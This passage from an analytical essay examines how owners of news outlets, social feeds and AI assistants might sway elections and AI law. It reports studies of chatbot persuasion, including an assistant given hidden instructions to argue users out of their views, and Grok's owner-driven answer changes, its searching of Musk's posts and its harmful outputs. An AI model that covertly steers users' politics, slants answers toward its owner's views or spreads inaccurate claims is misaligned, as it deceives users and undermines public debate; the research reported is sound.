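| Fox in 2000, original high figure (DellaVigna and Kaplan) | 0.7 | 35,000 | 70,000 | Yes | No |
| Early access to Mediaset (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei) | about 1 | 50,000 | 100,000 | Yes | No |
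| Sinclair in 2016 and 2020, low figure (Miho) | 4 | 200,000 | 400,000 | Yes | No |
| End of Berlusconi's dominance, low figure (Barone and colleagues) | 5.5 | 275,000 | 550,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Fox in 2008, from the model (Martin and Yurukoglu) | 6.34 | 317,000 | 634,000 | Yes | Yes |

The margin moves by less if some of these people would otherwise have stayed home rather than voted for the other side. Fox did raise turnout, so the changes for Fox are at the upper end.

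Only two of the estimates are large enough to overturn a 10-point lead, and neither applies easily to a single American network. One measures the effect of losing a near-monopoly, and the other depends on the model in which McCain loses as badly as Mondale did. The smaller estimates are better supported, but effects of that size could change the outcome only in close races.

A small shift in votes can decide an important election. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News gained Republicans about 200,000 votes nationwide in 2000, or 0.15 to 0.2 percent of the vote. Florida decided that election by 537 votes out of about 6 million. If Fox had its average effect there, it added around 10,000 Republican votes, and even a tenth of that would have exceeded the margin. In 2024, a shift of just under one point in each of Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin would have made Harris president. The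 best estimates of a single slanted outlet's effect are close to that size, some a little below it and some above.

A network's slant affects every race its viewers vote in, including the close ones, which in most years its owner cannot identify in advance. With 435 House seats at stake every two years, a few races are always close. When control of a chamber depends on those few, a shift of half a percentage point can decide who chairs the committees that write AI law. Another owner's network may cancel that shift by pushing the other way, and studies of a single outlet do not measure the net effect.

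### Coverage of the owners' own business

An owner of an AI company may care less about who wins elections than about what the public hears about his industry. In October 2025 NPR reported that the *Washington Post* had published three editorials within about two weeks that favored Bezos's business interests without mentioning them. One defended Trump's demolition of the East Wing of the White House to build a ballroom, to which Amazon had donated. Another supported the military's plans for small nuclear reactors, and Amazon had invested in a company that designs them. The third urged Washington's local government to allow self-driving cars sooner, shortly after Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, had named the city as its next market.

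After publishing the ballroom editorial, the *Post* added a sentence to it about Amazon's donation. The newspaper had routinely disclosed such links before. Two of the three subjects relate to AI, since self-driving cars are an AI product and technology companies want the reactors partly to power data centers.

The *Post*'s editorial board may have reached these positions without regard to Bezos's interests. He had announced in February 2025 that the opinion pages would defend "personal liberties and free markets", and a board with those views might favor reactors and robotaxis whoever owned Amazon. Disclosure would have let readers judge for themselves. NPR did not show that Bezos had asked for any of the three editorials. They were also opinion pieces, and because they were selected for matching his interests, they can't show how often the *Post* takes the other side.

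In 2000, Martin Gilens and Craig Hertzman studied newspapers' news reporting on a proposal to loosen the limits on how many television stations a company could own, which became part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Newspapers whose owners also had television stations, and stood to make a lot of money from the change, covered it more favorably than newspapers whose owners had nothing to gain. In 2016, Catie Snow Bailard found a similar pattern in coverage of *Citizens United*, which brought broadcasters more political advertising. AI law would likewise affect the businesses of today's media owners with AI fortunes.

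Neither study shows what caused the difference. Owners may have given orders, or editors may have guessed what they wanted. Reporters at a company that owned television stations may also have known more people who liked the bill.

No comparable study of AI coverage by outlets whose owners have AI fortunes appears to exist. One reason is that such a study would need a baseline, because the press can be friendly to the industry without an owner's influence. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets, none of them owned by an AI company, and found that nearly 60 percent of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. If the *Post* or CBS now published many cheerful stories about AI, that alone would not show that Bezos or the Ellisons had influenced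 the coverage.

The Skydance deals allow a cleaner comparison. Researchers could list events that every national newsroom had reason to cover, such as lawsuits against AI companies, reported accidents and votes on AI bills. They could then check how often and how prominently CBS and CNN reported these events before and after their sales, with ABC and NBC as the control group. They could also separate stories about Oracle and its customer OpenAI from stories about Google, Oracle's competitor in cloud computing. An owner who likes technology in general would soften coverage of all three companies, so softer coverage of only Oracle and OpenAI would more strongly suggest that the owner was protecting business interests.

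## Whether feeds and AI assistants give owners more influence than newspapers did

A newspaper owner works through editors and reporters, and everyone who buys the paper gets the same pages. The owner of a social network can change what people see by adjusting the program that ranks posts. The owner of an AI assistant controls a program that writes a separate answer for each person. Either owner could favor a politician or a policy without an editor's help. Findings on whether this moves more votes than a slanted newspaper depend heavily on whether researchers study paid volunteers or people going about their day.

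### How a feed ranks posts

In March 2023, five months after Musk bought Twitter, the company published much of the code behind its feed. It worked in four steps:

1. The program collects about 1,500 recent posts for a user, roughly half from accounts the user follows and half from strangers.
2. A model estimates how likely the user is to like, repost, reply to or report each post.
3. The program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. The published weights included 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report.
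4. It sorts the posts by score, drops those from blocked accounts, limits how many come from one author and inserts advertisements.

The weights matter a great deal. Suppose a user is choosing between a news report she would probably like and an angry argument she might answer.

| | News report | Angry argument |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 3% |
| Score if a reply counts 13.5 | 0.185 | 0.425 |
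| Score if a reply counts 1 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

With the published weights, the argument scores more than twice as high as the report. If an engineer cuts the weight of a reply to 1, the report scores higher. An engineer can therefore change which kind of political post people see without writing a rule about politics.

An owner can also multiply the scores of a single account's posts. In February 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Musk was angry that President Biden's post about the Super Bowl drew about 29 million views and his own about 9 million. Platformer said engineers worked through the night and raised the scores of Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000. In the example above, that would turn a score of 0.06 into 60, ahead of anything else in the feed. Musk denied that his posts had received more than their normal reach.

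Moderation lets an owner exert influence more directly, by deciding who can post. Musk restored Trump's account in November 2022, and a month later X suspended several journalists who had reported on an account that tracked Musk's private jet. His role in these decisions is undisputed because he announced or defended them himself.

Owners also choose the default setting, and most people never change it. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between the "For you" tab, which the algorithm fills, and the "Following" tab, which shows posts from accounts they follow, newest first. In one large survey, about three quarters of American users were on "For you", the default.

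Outsiders struggle to see how X's recommender works. The code Twitter published did not include the data that trained the model, and the company can change a weight at any time without telling anyone. X has since switched to a recommender built on Grok, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. X also ended free access to its data for most researchers in 2023.

### What X's feed did to opinions

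The best evidence comes from an experiment that X had no part in, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited American users through the polling company YouGov in July 2023 and paid each to stay on one of X's two feed tabs, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. Of these, 4,965 completed the final survey.

Among the 1,206 people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed moved to the right on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans cared about, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a good opinion of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalties and hostility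 toward the other party did not change.

Among the 3,759 people who had already been using the algorithm, those who switched to the chronological feed held much the same opinions at the end as those who didn't.

Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference to the accounts people follow. They paid several hundred participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also had more posts by political activists and fewer by news organizations, which made up 11.3 percent of it, compared with 26.7 percent of the chronological feed. Participants new to the algorithm began following conservative activists, whose posts stayed in their feeds even under the chronological setting. Someone who leaves the algorithm after years of using it still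 follows those accounts.

Another possible explanation is that people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed differ from other users in ways that no survey captures, and react differently to the same posts.

By the previous section's measure, the shift in opinion about the Trump investigations is a persuasion rate of 7 to 10 percent, depending on how many participants kept to the tab they were paid to use. That is at or just below the bottom of the range for partisan news. But the studies of partisan news mostly measured votes, and an opinion about a current story is probably easier to change than a vote. If a fifth of voters used X regularly and the algorithm moved all of them by 5 points, opinion in the whole electorate would shift by one point. That estimate is too high, because the effect appeared only in people new to the algorithm and seems to have come almost entirely from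 Republicans and independents.

The owner of an algorithmic feed may be able to slant it without losing users, and may even profit from the slant, whereas a channel like Fox accepted a smaller audience in order to slant its coverage. On X, people who switched to the algorithmic feed were less likely to cut back their use than people who stayed on the chronological one. The average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

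The slant is hard to blame on Musk, because an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favored right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, long before he bought the company. A program that selects posts people react to could produce the tilt by itself. The experiment also ended almost a year before Musk endorsed Trump, so it doesn't measure his later intentions or the Grok-based feed that X uses now. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by about two to one in both tabs.

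### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

Before the X study, most researchers would have said that feed algorithms have little political effect. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political posts, but their political attitudes and polarization did not measurably change.

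Gauthier and colleagues point out that this experiment only turned the algorithm off, and that turning off X's algorithm had no effect either. Meta's users had used the algorithmic feed for years, so the study could not show how it had already affected them. Meta's cooperation also raised doubts. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues showed in 2024 that the company had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, which cut the amount of untrustworthy news in the ordinary feed. Those changes would make the algorithm look less harmful than it usually was.

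Other experiments had people stop using Facebook. In 2018, this reduced polarization. Before the 2020 election, it seemed to lower support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set in advance.

An owner who deliberately reordered a feed could probably do more than these studies measured. In a 2025 experiment that Graham describes, researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing contempt for democracy or for political opponents up or down in people's X feeds. Showing fewer of these posts warmed people's feelings toward the other party by more than two points on a 100-point scale, a change that would normally take about three years. The researchers did this without X's help, which suggests that X could do it easily.

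### The jump in engagement with Musk's posts

Musk endorsed Trump on July 13, 2024, the day a gunman tried to kill Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania. The media scholars Graham and Andrejevic collected public engagement figures from January 1 to October 25, 2024, for Musk's account and other political accounts, including Donald Trump Jr. and Tucker Carlson on the right and Kamala Harris, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on the left.

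After July 13, views of Musk's posts rose 138 percent, retweets 238 percent and likes 186 percent. Other accounts also gained, as expected in the last months of a campaign, but Musk's posts gained about 6.4 million views beyond the general increase, according to *New research points to possible algorithmic bias on X* in Tech Policy Press.

The study can't show that anyone at X changed the algorithm. It raises only the "possibility" of favorable treatment. Musk had just become Donald Trump's most prominent supporter, after Trump survived an assassination attempt, and he went on to campaign for Trump and pay for much of his ground operation. Any account would have drawn more readers in those circumstances. Among the owners of the comparison accounts, only Harris, who became the Democratic candidate in July 2024, had a role in the election that changed as much. X has not released its ranking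 logs for that month, which would settle the question.

### How an AI assistant produces an answer

An assistant's answer depends on choices its owner makes at four stages:

1. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The company decides what goes into the collection.
2. In post-training, the company rewards the model for answers it prefers. Human raters follow written guidelines, or a second model that has learned from them scores the answers.
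3. Before each conversation, the company inserts instructions that users normally can't see. An engineer can rewrite these system instructions in minutes, and the change reaches every user.
4. For many questions, the assistant searches the web or, in Grok's case, posts on X. The company can rank some sources above others or exclude them.

The largest study of chatbot persuasion found that post-training and prompting can affect persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in the computing power used for pretraining. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. Ten times as much computing power in pretraining added about 1.6 percentage points to the average shift in opinion. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed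 only in post-training produced shifts 3.5 points apart. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence, rather than simply to be persuasive, raised the shift from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Giving it information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point.

Small models also became more persuasive when they drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model rated most likely to persuade. This made a model small enough to run on a laptop as persuasive as GPT-4o, so the owners of the biggest AI companies do not have a monopoly on persuasive chatbots. Their advantage over imitators is that hundreds of millions of people already ask their assistants for advice.

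### Persuasion in paid experiments

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarizes an experiment that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump in the 2024 election. The conversations moved support toward the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, whereas political advertising typically shifts votes by less than one percentage point. The chatbots moved voters who opposed their candidate more than those who already supported the candidate, and they were more persuasive when they discussed policies rather than personality. The effect was more than 10 points on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, which most voters knew less about.

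About a third of the opinion shift in Lin's experiment remained a month later, as did between 36 and 42 percent in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. Most of the shift had therefore faded, but a company that controls an assistant can repeat the conversation.

The chatbots were also wrong fairly often. Their claims for right-leaning candidates were less accurate than those for left-leaning ones in every country Lin's team studied. In the British experiments, the settings that made a model most persuasive also raised the share of inaccurate claims from 16 to almost 30 percent. But telling a model to invent facts did not make it more convincing. People seem to respond to the number of claims, and a model gets more claims wrong when it makes more of them.

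In text conversations, AI models are more persuasive than professional persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared current models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters against the model that had beaten them barely helped. The gap disappeared only when the model had to write short messages at human speed. In a separate test, a model raised over three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did.

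Chatbots can influence people's actions as well as their opinions. *Nature*'s commentators could not say whether the shifts in opinion would lead to action, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on whether people signed real petitions.

All these participants had agreed to join a study and discuss politics with a machine that argued with them, unlike someone who asks an assistant for a recipe.

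### Persuasion in ordinary use

The closest test of what an owner could do secretly finished in October 2026. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own assistant and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, when people had got used to it, the researchers divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups:

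- One group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- A second group used an ordinary assistant.
- A third group used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

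One open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion (0.034). On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points, while the hidden campaign shifted it by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The main obstacle was that people rarely had conversations in which the assistant could bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had heard it mention the subject. The figure rose to 60 percent after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. They had chosen basic income because it comes up in talk about jobs and money. Abortion came up in 0.04 percent of conversations and immigration in 0.3 percent.

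Real users behave much the same way. In the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the midterms, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01 percent.

The rarity of the arguments only partly explains the smaller effect, because even people who heard them changed their views much less than people in the open debate. A passing remark in a conversation about a household budget is less persuasive than a debate. The assistant said about 54 words on basic income per conversation, against 212 in the open debate.

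Users whose assistant had hidden instructions also rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they sent about as many messages as everyone else during the eight weeks. As with Sinclair's local stations, dissatisfaction did not drive the audience away, at least in that time. Suspicion may still make an assistant less persuasive, since DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased.

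A one-point shift could still decide a close election. If half the voters in a country used the same assistant, one point among them would be half a point overall, about as much as Republicans gained from Fox News in 2000. In the experiment, the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and picked an issue on which few Americans have firm views, which should have made persuasion easier. But they changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a company could also retrain its model or choose slanted sources, and could go on for years.

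An owner might gain more influence through an assistant on questions that people ask it. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant over four weeks. For half of them, the assistant had instructions to present social media favorably. That group's opinions of social media improved by 0.168 standard deviations, and more than half of the gain remained three weeks later. A student or a legislator's aide who asks an assistant whether AI companies need stricter rules is in a similar position, and the company that wrote the assistant's instructions has a direct interest in the answer.

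### What xAI changed in Grok

Grok's interventions are the best documented of any assistant's, partly because its users keep catching them. Vergnolle cites an outside estimate that Grok had about 83.5 million monthly users in late 2025, far fewer than ChatGPT has.

In February 2025, users who asked Grok for its instructions found one to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it.

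In May, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Musk, who was born there, had made similar claims. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions and promised to publish them from then on. Nobody has shown that Musk ordered either change, but in both cases someone inside xAI could alter a political answer for millions of people without anyone else's approval.

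Musk was more directly involved in the events of that summer. In June he complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" when it answered that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadlier since 2016, and he said he was working on it. Early in July he announced a major improvement. Grok's new instructions were to treat viewpoints from the media as biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Two days later it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the posts and apologized, and presumably had not wanted that result.

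The *New York Times* tested versions of Grok from those months with 41 political questions from NORC, a research group at the University of Chicago. By July 11, the answers to more than half had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy, though answers to some social questions, such as abortion, had moved to the left. The newspaper also reported that when a user asked for the biggest threat to Western civilization, Grok answered misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, Grok's answer was low birth rates, one of Musk's main concerns.

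Elon Musk's change to Grok is the clearest known case of an owner changing an AI assistant's political answer because he disagreed with it. He did it in public, and many of his users probably wanted it. He argues that other companies' assistants lean left and that he is correcting a bias. Google has also adjusted its model on contested subjects. In February 2024, Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers of the Nazi era, and Google said it had tuned the program to show a range of people and had failed to anticipate cases where that made no sense.

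Owners may not need to give instructions to influence an AI assistant's answers. In July 2025, users noticed that the new Grok 4 searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions about subjects like Israel and Gaza. None of its published instructions required this. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that, as xAI's product, it should find out what the company or Musk thought. Newspaper editors who guess what their proprietor wants behave similarly. xAI then instructed Grok not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs.

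No one has measured whether any of these changes altered users' opinions. In tests by Hackenburg and colleagues, an early version of Grok 3 moved people's opinions by about 9 points when told to persuade them. The field experiment suggests that a quiet change of instructions would have much less effect. Outsiders can check an assistant for changes by asking it the same question every day and comparing the answers, as the *Times* did, but nobody outside X can see a representative sample of its feeds.

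### The Digital Services Act and X

The European Union has gone furthest in trying to open feeds to inspection. Its Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Articles 34 and 35 require these companies to assess the risks their services create, including risks to elections and public debate, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also offer a feed that is not based on profiling the user, keep a public archive of advertisements, give researchers access to public data and pay for independent audits. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Brussels charges Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram* that the European Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

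The right to a different feed may help less than it appears to. If the X experiment is a guide, people who turn off the algorithm after years of use keep following the accounts it led them to. Access to data may matter more, because researchers would no longer need paid volunteers and browser extensions.

In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, or about 0.015 percent of Musk's fortune, in the first fine under the Digital Services Act. The Commission objected to X's blue checkmarks, which looked like proof of identity although anyone could buy one, and to its inadequate advertising archive. It also found that X had obstructed researchers so much that they could no longer study several risks, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

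X agreed to give eligible researchers free access to public data and to stop contractually barring them from collecting it, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The board of national regulators that advises the Commission considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of its weak audit. The Commission accepted it anyway in July, after clarifying several points, and gave X six months to carry it out.

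The inquiries that bear on political influence remain open. In January 2025, a week after Musk interviewed a leader of the far-right party Alternative for Germany on X before a German election, the European Commission ordered X to hand over internal documents about its recommender system and to preserve records of future changes to it. A year later, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced that the Commission had widened that inquiry and opened another into Grok, which X users had been asking to undress people in photographs, including children. The wider inquiry also covers X's switch to a Grok-based feed, which PPC Land reported at the time.

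Neither had produced a decision by early December 2026. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok, although people use it inside X every day. X also rated the spread of child sexual abuse images a low risk, and Grok then produced at least 23,000 such images. Vergnolle argues that if regulators can't act on plainly illegal material, they have little hope of dealing with disinformation.

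The EU's case against TikTok shows what regulators might demand of a feed. In November the Commission provisionally found that TikTok had failed to assess how its "For You" feed leads people into long runs of similar, harmful videos. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, thinks the finding has consequences for other large platforms with similar feeds. However, the finding concerns mental health and body image, and the Commission has not yet ruled on the political slant of any feed.

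X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's case. This was the department's second intervention on behalf of a Musk company in three months, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). American officials say the law amounts to censorship and reaches companies outside Europe's jurisdiction. The Commission replies that it applies the law objectively and that the court will decide.

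The objection has some force. The law does not define a risk to public debate precisely, and a company facing a fine of 6 percent of turnover may delete lawful posts to be safe. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge of the law, wrote to Musk to remind him of his duties under it, hours before Musk was to interview Trump live on X. The Commission said it had not agreed to the letter's timing or wording. But a politician had used the law to warn a media owner about a conversation with a presidential candidate, which is close to what the defenders of *Buckley* fear.

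The fine rests on duties to label accounts honestly, archive advertisements and give researchers access, which officials can enforce without judging anyone's opinions or deciding which posts are harmful. The inquiry into X's recommender is riskier, because the Commission would be policing speech if it ordered X to show fewer posts from a particular party. Ordering X to disclose the recommender's weights, record any boost to a single account and let outsiders test the feed would give voters evidence about what Musk does with his network without restricting any posts.

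## What AI companies' election money achieved in 2026

AI companies and their investors can reach voters by buying advertisements, without owning a network or a feed. In the 2026 midterms, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures that Stan took from White's spending tracker. Musk gave about six times as much, $486 million, according to Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026). The AI super PACs wanted friendlier AI laws, while Musk's money went toward electing Republicans. Democrats took both chambers, but much of the money may still have had an effect, because donors can gain influence over a law without winning a close race.

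### The Fairshake method

AI donors copied their strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies paid for. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) put its spending in the 2024 elections at $200 million. The method has four parts:

1. Build a fund so large, and announce it so early, that lawmakers think about it before they vote.
2. Support friendly candidates in both parties, most of them near-certain winners.
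3. Spend heavily against a few opponents as a warning to the rest. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a California Democrat running for the Senate, and $40 million against Sherrod Brown, then a Democratic senator from Ohio. Both lost.
4. Run advertisements about whatever moves voters in that race, and seldom mention the industry.

A few attacks can influence many lawmakers. Suppose a fund can afford ten attacks, and 100 lawmakers are thinking of supporting a bill it opposes. Each has a one-in-ten chance of being attacked. If a lawmaker thinks an attack would cut her chance of re-election by 20 points, supporting the bill cuts it by 2 points on average. If she thinks an attack would cut it by only 5 points, the average loss is half a point. The threat works only while lawmakers believe that attacks hurt their chances, so a fund has good reason to claim credit for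 defeats it may not have caused.

Fairshake's donors got much of what they wanted. In 2025 Congress passed a law on stablecoins, digital currencies whose value is tied to the dollar, and CNBC reported significant progress on a broader crypto bill. Trump also supported the industry, so it is unclear how much Fairshake contributed. Andreessen Horowitz helped fund both Fairshake and the AI group Leading the Future, and Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, also advised Fairshake.

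AI super PACs were just as reluctant to talk about their industry. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future funded an ad praising Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", and another praising Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". Its rival Public First also backed a Republican and a Democrat in Texas with ads that never mentioned AI. The nearest hint of AI in one television ad for Gober was a line about technology investment to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The super PAC spent about $372,000 airing it before the March primary, which he won.

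Donors have reason to leave AI out of their ads when the subject is unpopular. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. But leaving AI out is worse for democratic oversight of the technology, because people who voted for Gober as a Trump supporter did not choose his position on AI law, while Gober knows who paid for the ad.

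### Who paid, and what they wanted

| Group | Main donors | Aim | Raised | Known spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Greg and Anna Brockman; Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Light regulation and one national rulebook in place of state laws | Over $140m by April 2026, by its own count | Over $24m on primaries by the end of June; about $10m on the general election |
| Public First | Anthropic; others mostly undisclosed | Stronger safeguards; state laws kept unless Congress passes a comprehensive one | $80m by the end of June, by its own count | $20m by the end of June |
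| Meta's state committees | Meta | Friendly state legislators, notably in Texas and California | $65m, of which Meta took back $25m | At most $40m of Meta's money |

Leading the Future began with about $100 million and said it would help friendly candidates of both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back (Fortune, 2025). It gives most of its money to two other super PACs, Think Big, aimed at Democratic voters, and American Mission, aimed at Republican ones. By April, it and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Koltai found $125 million in contributions from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders listed in federal filings. The network had just over $20 million left after the election.

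The network spent at least $100 million by these figures, less than half of it on advertising for or against congressional candidates. It also funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. The rest is harder to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's analysis of the filings, says the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

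Public First's main organization is a dark money nonprofit. Anthropic has announced $40 million in gifts to it and barred it from spending the money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to Public First's super PAC. The restriction on Anthropic's gifts is weaker than it seems, because money for public education can free other donations for campaigns. By early November, the nonprofit had given $15.4 million to a super PAC that backs Democrats and $7.9 million to one that backs Republicans.

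The two networks disagree less than their competing ads suggest. CNBC found that both support some rules for AI, including protections for children online. Both also have donors with a commercial interest in the result. Tougher rules might help Anthropic if they slowed its rivals, and Leading the Future's donors own stakes in OpenAI. Neither network represented people who oppose all data centers.

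Meta's spending is closest to the combination of money and media channels that worries critics, because Zuckerberg controls both the company's budget and its feeds. Its committees worked on elections in the states, where legislators were writing AI laws while Congress was not. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reported in mid-October that Meta had received $25 million back. Google joined Meta in funding another committee in California.

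### The New York 12th District primary

Almost half of what the two networks spent on 2026 primaries went to one race in Manhattan. Jerry Nadler, a Democrat, was retiring from a House seat so safe for his party that the Democratic primary would almost certainly decide his successor. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had worked for the data company Palantir, entered the race in October 2025. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards.

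Leading the Future attacked Bores early. In one ad, it warned that laws like RAISE would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". It spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan. Crypto billionaire Chris Larsen's super PAC spent another $3.3 million on his side.

The published totals differ because they cover different groups. Sledge counted $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all their primaries. The NPR story *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (WYSU, 2026) reports more than $23 million from groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and more than $29 million from all AI and technology groups. NPR disclosed that it receives financial support from Anthropic.

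On June 23, Micah Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote. Bores came second, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was a distant third. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety, but the industry had not attacked him. He then pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores, according to Fortune (2026).

Neither side got the result it paid for. Leading the Future's target, Bores, lost, but the seat went to another supporter of the same law. Public First and its allies outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one and still lost. NPR suggested that Leading the Future's ads may even have helped Bores by making him better known in a crowded field. No poll can settle whether they helped or hurt him overall, because both sides were advertising to the same voters.

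Leading the Future may have cared more about influencing other politicians than about Bores himself. White told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law, and that super PACs use such races to warn candidates who might support stricter rules. But on the same day, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had refused White House requests to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for a state Senate seat after attacking AI money, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). One candidate's win doesn't rule out that others were scared off. Researchers could test this by checking whether state legislators, particularly those planning to run for Congress, introduced fewer AI bills after the attack on Bores.

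### The retreat from contested races

After New York, the AI networks largely avoided close races. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and about $10 million by the end, mostly in safe seats. It still had $34 million in cash, according to its most recent filing.

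Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign money, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public hates data centers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But a donor who wants grateful lawmakers may prefer safe seats in any year, because the winner will almost certainly be grateful.

The largest exception was in South Carolina, where super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate, according to Stan. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, put the figure at nearly $4.1 million. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the election.

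Smaller sums also failed to win seats. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent about $2.1 million supporting Republicans in the Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas Senate races, and all four lost. In North Carolina's 1st District, Leading the Future spent $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout in the Republican primary. A group campaigning for stronger AI rules then spent $612,000 against her in the general election, and an ad attacked her for having an AI super PAC's support. She lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis. The race is a rare case of the backlash argument being used against a candidate, but the ad's effect is unknown because nobody tested it on randomly chosen voters.

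Public First's side had one notable success in Colorado's 8th District, where Manny Rutinel, a Democrat, unseated the Republican Gabe Evans. Public First had spent $600,000 against Evans, and Larsen's super PAC had spent $977,000 on Rutinel in the primary.

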